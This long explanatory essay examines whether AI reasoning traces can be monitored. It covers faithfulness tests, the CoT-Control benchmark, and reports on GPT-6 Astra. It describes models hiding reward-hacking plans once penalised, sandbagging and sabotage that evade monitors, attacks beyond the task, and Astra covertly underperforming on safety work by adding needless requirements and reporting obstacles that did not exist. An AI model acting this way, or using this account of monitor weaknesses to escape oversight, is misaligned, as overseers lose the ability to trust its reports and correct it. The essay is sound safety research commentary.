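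Sentence 13 is typical of the results. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, had the largest effect on the final answer, ahead of recalled facts and calculations. Calculations rank highest in an older test, in which the trace is interrupted after each sentence and the model must answer immediately. An interrupted model can use a result only once it has written it down, so this test captures the effect of the calculation but not of the earlier decision that made the calculation almost inevitable.

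Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. The parts of the model that focus on a few earlier sentences again attended most to plans, doubts and checks. The attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its resampling score, at about 0.2.

Redundancy can make an important idea look unimportant. Suppose resampling replaces the leap-year agent's sentence "I will return the expected date for that one input" with a remark about the calendar table. Two sentences later, the agent may settle on the same shortcut in other words. The score would then be near zero because the agent reached the shortcut without that sentence, even though the plan may have mattered. A high score shows that the sentence changed what followed, but not that it did so for the reason a reader would assume.

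The test also requires a lot of computation. A trace of average length takes about 14,400 continuations, which is probably why the main analysis covers only twenty traces from one small model.

### Corrupting a step

Resampling inserts sentences that the model might have written itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead insert a mistake and see whether the model follows it. They take a question the model has answered correctly and change one step of its reasoning, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7 or confidently asserting a wrong option. They then delete everything after that step and have the model continue. The model may ignore the mistake, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

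Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model:

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Ignores the mistake | Corrects it | Follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model almost always reached the right answer on easy arithmetic, whatever the corrupted step contained, but it followed the written mistake much more often on harder questions.

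The comparison is not quite fair because the arithmetic questions had altered numbers while the others had altered claims. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of mistake on both kinds of question. The model followed altered numbers 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic but 64.5% of the time on harder, multi-step arithmetic. For altered claims, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%. Difficulty also made a large difference among the exam questions, which all have the same format. The model followed the mistake 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts.

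How difficult a question is depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate on all three sets and followed the mistake more often on each, including 65.5% of the time on the hardest. But a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed it only 16.8% of the time on that set, although it normally answered just 20.2% of those questions correctly. Its training as a reasoning model may have made it less likely to rely on its own trace without checking it. Jia and Mu tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and nobody has yet run this test on a frontier model.

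The labels also limit the conclusions. Whether a mistake is labeled as ignored or corrected depends heavily on the judge's instructions. On the same continuations, the share of ignored mistakes ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the prompt. The share of mistakes that the model followed did not depend on the prompt, but human annotators found a lower share on the hardest set, 24% in a random sample compared with 44% under the paper's own labels. They found 15% for exam questions and 0% for school arithmetic, so the trend remains but is weaker.

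This supports part of Korbak and colleagues' argument, namely that models depend on their written reasoning when tasks are hard. Jia and Mu are less hopeful about monitoring. They conclude that the trace gives a monitor no information on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks the model may follow a bad step before anyone can intervene.

The first half of that claim goes too far. Even if an agent can take a shortcut without writing "I will return the expected date", the sentence may still accurately report what it is about to do. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures how the text affects the answer, not whether the text reflects the computation. As for the second half, a monitor that reads each step as it appears has at least some chance of stopping the model.

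### Right answers with invalid steps

Models also make mistakes of their own in their traces, sometimes while still reaching a correct answer. These mistakes are hard to count in ordinary prose, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. iGSM is a set of artificial word problems whose generator records which quantities each step has to use, which lets a program check every step.

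One of the problems asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh with 21 manatees, each of which has 18 organs of one kind and 21 of another. The solver should add 18 and 21, which makes 16 because all arithmetic wraps around at 23, and then multiply by the number of manatees. Suppose a model adds 18 to the number of manatees instead of to the second organ count. The step makes no sense, but its arithmetic is correct. The model still gets 16 because both numbers are 21, and it goes on to reach the right answer.

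The team trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, showing them only valid traces with at most 15 operations. They then tested one of these models on 4,096 problems at each length, including longer problems than any it had trained on:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share | Invalid traces that look fine without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
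| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In about half of those traces, a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity, as in the manatee example. A safety team that found traces reliable on familiar problems would therefore have been overconfident about harder ones.

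Other experiments in the paper altered the training traces. Some models trained on traces from unrelated problems. They wrote irrelevant traces at test time too, yet correctly answered 82% of problems of the familiar length. A model trained without traces scored 88%, so the irrelevant text apparently didn't help. In another version, the team scrambled the words and symbols in roughly the first 30% of each training trace. This model also wrote scrambled openings, and none of its traces passed the check. But it correctly answered 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model trained without traces. A trace can evidently help a model even when people can't read part of it.

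Even a trace with no unnecessary steps may give the wrong impression of how the model works. Earlier researchers found that iGSM models compute only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training question had asked for the last quantity in a chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked for an earlier quantity, the model sometimes continued toward the end of the chain. This raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations. The effect is small, but in those cases the model seems to have been following a habit from training.

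None of this shows that the traces are unfaithful. A model that writes down the wrong quantity may also have computed with it, in which case the trace accurately records a bad calculation. Puduppully and colleagues say that they didn't measure this, and that tiny models trained on one kind of puzzle are a poor guide to frontier systems.

### The same trace under all four tests

These tests can give different results for the same trace without any of them being wrong. The table shows invented results from applying the tests to the leap-year agent.

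| Test | Invented result | What follows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note that a senior colleague likes quick fixes | The agent takes the shortcut only when the note is there, and never mentions it | The trace omits something that affected the decision | Whether the reason it did write, saving time, also played a part |
| Resample "Rewriting the calendar table would take too long" | Shortcuts fall from 90 in 100 runs to 40 | The sentence makes the shortcut more likely | Whether the agent cares about time, or the sentence merely turned its attention away from the proper repair |
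| Change "29 February" to "28 February" in the trace and let the agent continue | The agent still edits the code for 29 February | It didn't rely on the date in its trace | Whether it normally would, since it can also read the date in the test file |
| Check the claim that no other test uses a leap year | Another test does | The argument for the shortcut is unsound | Whether the agent believed the claim or depended on it |

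An auditor who ran only the first test might dismiss the trace as a cover story, while one who ran only the second might conclude that it explains the shortcut.

### The dispute over whether a trace explains anything

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation of a model's decision without checking it some other way. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the wrong fault.

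For a trace to count as faithful, Barez and colleagues require all of the following:

- Its steps are sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.
- The conclusion depends on them, so that reversing a step would change the answer.
- It discloses every relevant cause of the conclusion.

They then collect evidence that traces violate each requirement. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked an option because the right answer had always appeared in that position in the prompt, but their traces never mentioned position. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. For example, one might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the right value, 13, a few lines later. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

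The first two requirements are stricter than faithfulness as most researchers use the word. A model that adds the wrong quantity and writes this down has described its computation accurately but fails the soundness requirement. On school arithmetic, Gemma ignored corrupted steps in 94.5% of cases, so most of its written sums there would fail the second requirement even if they matched what it computed internally.

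In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not by itself show that a trace is unfaithful. A transformer's computation is spread over many activations at once, and a written account has to compress it into a single line of argument. This always leaves something out, so an omission shows only that the trace is incomplete. To conclude more, they argue, one has to assume that the computation could be cleanly written out as a series of steps.

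The experiments used questions that require combining several facts. Many of the reasoning traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed more computation, which suggests that some omissions depend on the test conditions.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test can't show that the rest of a trace is false. But the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to describe every detail of the computation. They object when it omits causes that matter, and a professor's remark that changed the answer surely matters. If a model marks down a job applicant because of a remark about their age, and its trace discusses only qualifications, the employer needs to know about the remark whether the trace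 is called unfaithful or incomplete.

Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using traces to communicate with models, as long as they verify important conclusions with causal tests such as activation patching. Both papers are compatible with that advice.

A reasoning trace can leave out a great deal and still reveal the one thing a safety team needs to know. METR gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed chain of thought to use the clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one. Monitors also detected complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning, which is promising for catching elaborate plots. However, detecting that a model used a clue doesn't establish that the rest of its account is accurate.

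METR's finding applies only when the model needs to write out its reasoning. The raw emails used by Gema and colleagues required more inference than a plain summary, but models recorded their decisions less often with the emails, perhaps because they could work out the user's views without writing anything down. In their study of passing details, Duzan and Cooper Stickland also found that forcing models to connect scattered facts raised detection only to about half. To rely on METR's result, a developer would have to show that its own model can't do the harmful part of a task silently, because models differ in how much they can do without writing.

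## How training and architecture change what models write

How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes, depend on its training and architecture. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models could hardly change their reasoning traces on request. In September, it released a model that could change traces of moderate length on request more than half the time. Most of the measurements come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

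### Penalising bad thoughts

In March 2025 OpenAI reported on an attempt to train a model not to write thoughts such as "Let's hack" in its trace. Researchers used a monitor to read the traces during reinforcement learning and penalised those that showed an intention to cheat. The model wrote fewer such thoughts but kept cheating, so the monitor had less evidence of the cheating.

The rewards explain why. Suppose the leap-year agent earns 1 point if all the tests pass and loses 1 point if the monitor flags a thought. Suppose also that it manages a proper repair 40% of the time.

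| What the agent does | Tests pass | Monitor flags the trace | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the proper repair | 40% | Never | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and writes down the plan | Always | Always | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut without writing down the plan | Always | Never | 1 |

Training makes the outcome in the third row more likely, because the penalty applies to the sentence and the agent can manage without it. If a task needed a plan too long to work out silently, the agent would succeed less often without writing the plan down, so training would push it to disguise the plan instead. Penalising the edited code would give the agent a reason to stop cheating, but this requires a grader that can recognise the cheat in the code.

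OpenAI has since committed to not training directly on the reasoning of its frontier models, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning. This can happen without any change in policy if a grader meant to receive only the answer also receives the reasoning. The effect is hard to establish afterwards. If incriminating thoughts become rarer, the model may be behaving better or it may have learned to leave them out. Telling these apart requires comparing the model with a copy trained without the mistake, and testing its behaviour in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning.

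### Control over the trace

A model might also deliberately hide its reasoning from a monitor. To do this, it must be able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, an ability researchers call controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a benchmark for this ability, CoT-Control, in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established test, such as a science question or a software repair, with an instruction about the chain of thought. For example, the model may have to reason entirely in lowercase letters, avoid a keyword that would normally come up in solving the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

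None of these instructions involves wrongdoing. The benchmark assumes that a model that can't keep a forbidden word out of its reasoning would also struggle to keep a plan out. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would check whether models with bad aims of their own can hide them. It also warns that models can control some features of their traces better than others, so a score based on a short list of instructions may be too high or too low.

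OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, and current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI probably left that model out of its range because it dates from early 2025 and was no longer current. The models were better at following the same kind of instruction in their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3% according to The Decoder. They also often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

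Several conditions changed the scores:

- Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off.
- Models that reasoned for longer had less control.
- Telling a model that it was being monitored or evaluated raised its score by up to four percentage points.
- Prompts that a program had optimised to raise the score worked on the instructions used to find them, but poorly on new kinds of instruction.
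- In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, control fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of reinforcement learning.

The last result was especially welcome because it suggested that the method that developers use to make models reason would also make their reasoning harder to fake. OpenAI described low controllability as "a feature, not a bug", but said that nobody understood why the scores were low or knew whether they would stay low. It promised to report the scores for each new frontier model as an early warning.

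In a report from April, METR (2026) trained open reasoning models on examples in which the trace obeys one set of instructions, then tested them on CoT-Control. The models became meaningfully better at following instructions in their traces, so their earlier failure was due at least partly to a lack of practice.

The warning came within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, all for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

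| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Trace length matters when comparing these scores with earlier ones. In March, OpenAI reported a score of 0.3% in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for traces of 10,000 characters, which is probably 2,000 tokens or more. Control is harder to maintain over a longer trace, so comparing 0.3% with 60.9% would exaggerate the change. The three figures in the table cover the same range of lengths, and they also show a very large increase.

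Reinforcement learning is a large part of how OpenAI trains its models, and in November a study of those models by Pachocki and colleagues found that it can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. This seems to conflict with the finding about OLMo, but both can be true. OLMo's training rewarded right answers to mathematics problems, and that reward doesn't favour traces that follow requests about their wording. A frontier model is trained on a much wider range of tasks, many of which presumably reward following instructions closely, and this tendency may spread from its answers to its traces. METR's experiment makes this plausible because its models were trained on one set of instructions and tested on another. Other explanations are possible, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics was always a weak basis for predicting how frontier models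 would behave.

### What monitors miss in GPT-6 Astra

The skill that lets a model write in lowercase on request could also help it get past a monitor, and there is some evidence that Astra can do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. In a passage that The Stack quotes, the card describes Astra's monitorability as significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths".

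Part of the change may be that Astra writes less reasoning, especially when it detects monitoring. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings, so a monitor could have examined only the model's actions.

OpenAI found no sign of steganography, which means hiding the real reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. Good steganography would, by definition, be hard to find. If Astra can't use it, Astra can hide a plan only by leaving it out of the trace, which requires carrying out the plan without writing it down. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker as models become able to do more without writing it down.

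OpenAI also stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is evidence of better behaviour if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if the flags depend partly on what the monitor reads in the trace, a model that writes less about its misbehaviour would receive fewer of them for the same conduct. In a note added to the card a few days later, OpenAI asks readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of monitoring, among other things.

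The same note also affects the card's measure of "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the work instead of concentrating on the task. OpenAI revised the measure's description to emphasise that it counts only metagaming written in the model's trace. A low count could therefore mean that a model has stopped metagaming or that it has stopped writing about it.

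A later case came from ordinary work, where nobody had told the model to hide anything. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account, in which researchers noticed that on AI safety tasks Astra abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary requirements, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors flagged nothing.

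OpenAI then built a test with matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. The gap grew by half when the instructions also told Astra to be careful. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such difference.

Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks the model may treat these tasks as suspicious and avoid refusing openly. The effect of the instruction to be careful fits that explanation, and some traces did contain a brief ethical doubt. For a monitor, the motive makes little difference, because safety work got worse either way and most of the traces lacked the usual evidence of a decision. OpenAI found the problem because people noticed bad work and then compared results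 across matched tasks.

Astra's traces can still give a monitor useful evidence. When AISI tested the model in simulated computer networks, it completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express reports that the model often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning before exceeding them.

The trend continued with the next release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as "better at evading" trace monitoring than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and as more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi expects that trace monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

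### Reasoning without writing

OpenAI's reassurance about Astra depends on how hard a problem the model can solve without a chain of thought. Researchers call this its no-CoT capability and measure it by giving the model problems that it must answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts very different problems on one scale by using the time a person typically needs to solve them. The study covers 43 benchmarks and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that solves 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of six-minute problems and 20% of forty-minute problems without a chain of thought has a time horizon of six minutes.

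A horizon of six minutes refers to how long the work takes a human, while the model answers almost immediately. The model can't necessarily do every six-minute human task silently, because the figure averages over tasks that suit models to very different degrees.

In December 2026, AISI estimated that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and do so without writing out any reasoning. The figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* independently estimates Astra's figure at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which is less precise than AISI's estimate but consistent with it. The paper cites an earlier AISI figure of 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

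The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite, leaving too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. The researchers had to assume that it would fail at much longer tasks and test how the estimate changed with the number of such tasks they imagined. The direction of change is much clearer than the exact figure. Based on data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast was that silent horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may have reached that level in September 2026.

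It improved most on tasks that require many dependent steps, such as following a chain of references through a table or solving a logic puzzle. These tasks should most require a written trace, according to the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues. The argument still holds for long enough chains of steps, but the model can now complete more steps before it has to start writing.

Architecture is one cause. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra introduced recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer can return a result to its lower layers only by writing a token. With recurrent depth, the output of a later layer goes straight back into an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before it writes a token. This saves memory. A 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model, and would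 cost less to run.

This raises the earlier limit of about $kL$ dependent steps for $L$ layers and $k$ written tokens. If the model goes through the whole stack $r$ times for each token, the limit becomes

$$N_{\max} \approx k\,r\,L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \approx \frac{N}{rL}$$

tokens are enough for a chain of $N$ steps. With 100 layers, a chain of 100,000 steps needs at least 1,000 tokens in an ordinary model, 500 if the model loops twice and 100 if it loops ten times. (Models rarely get close to these limits, and a developer may loop only some of the layers.) At ten loops, a monitor would have a tenth as much text from which to reconstruct the same amount of work.

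Astra uses far fewer than ten loops, if OpenAI's description is right. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September that the depth of computation in its frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Understanding AI cites a test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. On a task where Fable 5.1 succeeds half the time, that would mean about 90% for Astra. A factor of two in depth seems small for so large a difference, so other changes must have contributed unless silent reasoning improves very steeply with depth. Critics are more concerned about future models, because if a little looping makes models better and cheaper, developers have good reason to try more.

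Redwood Research has proposed measuring opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between points where a model's reasoning passes through natural language. More looping increases the depth, and a written token that carries the reasoning interrupts the chain. The definition is meant to exclude cases where a model reasons in its activations and merely encodes them as words that look like language. But text from any normal kind of training still counts as natural language, even if the training makes it illegible. A low depth would therefore show that the reasoning often passes through words, but someone would still have to check that people can understand them.

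Architecture isn't the whole explanation, since Pachocki and colleagues also link silent reasoning to the quality of the base model. They measure that quality by perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of

$$-\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

over the tokens of a text that the model has not seen. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports OpenAI's figures on a fixed sample of its own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model among 2.1.

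Better prediction is a harder cause to deal with than recurrent depth. A developer could refuse to use recurrent depth and give up some efficiency, but better prediction is the aim of pretraining, and nobody would build a worse base model just to make it write more. Recurrent depth also can't explain the first rise in controllability, which was almost tenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, because it only arrived later, with Astra.

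OpenAI calls both no-CoT capability and controllability "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that can reason silently may still write down most of its reasoning, a tendency Korbak and colleagues call propensity. Inc. Russia, reporting on the November study, notes that in some tests the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. Conversely, OpenAI warned in March that low controllability doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to monitor, since training could degrade the trace without the model using any skill at controlling it. Despite these reservations, Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. AISI had reached a similar view in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight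 would change.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been pressing it on this subject: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors on the 2025 monitorability position paper, and Korbak had also worked on CoT-Control and the November study. On the day Astra launched, Korbak had written publicly that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability and that trace monitoring had no good substitute.

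The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was the concerns he had been raising for months. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

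According to Understanding AI, Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI rejects the claim of retaliation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the firings were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They gave no details, saying that employment matters are private.

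The researchers also deny a rumour at OpenAI that they were the source for a September article in The Information, which described the new model as better than any before it at concealing its reasoning.

The published evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers are describing private conversations, and OpenAI hasn't said what its investigation found. The company may also have had a genuine complaint about how they handled information and been less willing to forgive it because they were critics. The two sides disagree much more sharply about the dismissals than about the technical question. The researchers' letter asked frontier companies not to proceed with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI replied that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, but it didn't promise to stop any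 particular development. A month later, OpenAI predicted in its own study that the decline in monitorability would continue.

### Limits on development and training for informative traces

Hindustan Times reports that Pachocki has since suggested a form for such a commitment. Developers would agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity or another measure they can all track, and exceed it only after reaching a specific milestone in safety monitoring. This usefully ties the limit to one of the causes of silent reasoning. But companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their perplexity scores may not be comparable, and perplexity may not capture improvements made after pretraining. It would also understate the effect of recurrent depth to the extent that looping improves a model's reasoning more than its predictions. Redwood's measure of depth could fill that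 gap if companies disclosed enough about their architectures.

Another possibility is to train models to write better traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which one can write as

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C).$$

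Here $X$ is the prompt, $C$ is the trace, $Y$ is the output, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the output, in bits. Suppose the leap-year agent takes the shortcut half the time. Someone who knows only the prompt has 1 bit of uncertainty about what it will do. If every trace contains the plan, reading it removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every trace is just "I will fix the bug", the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

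The method needs no monitor or labelled examples, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor detects. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become less useful. Training had compressed the first model's traces, the second model had learned to fool a monitor, and the third model's traces had changed because of the documents it was trained on. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the method helped both monitors and activation probes predict unsafe responses and made the traces more relevant to the final answer.

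These are test models, and we don't yet know whether the method works on a model like Astra. A trace can also predict an output perfectly while leaving out what caused it. For example, if a colleague's remark led the agent to take the shortcut, the agent can write "I will return the expected date for that one input" and earn the full reward without mentioning the colleague.

Read literally, OpenAI's commitment not to train on traces would rule out rewarding disclosure in them, a drawback of firm promises that Korbak and colleagues warned about. The 2025 experiments gave a good reason for the commitment, because the penalty they used rewarded concealment. A reward for disclosure gives models the opposite incentive. If traces keep losing information even when developers don't train on them, leaving them alone may no longer be the cautious choice.
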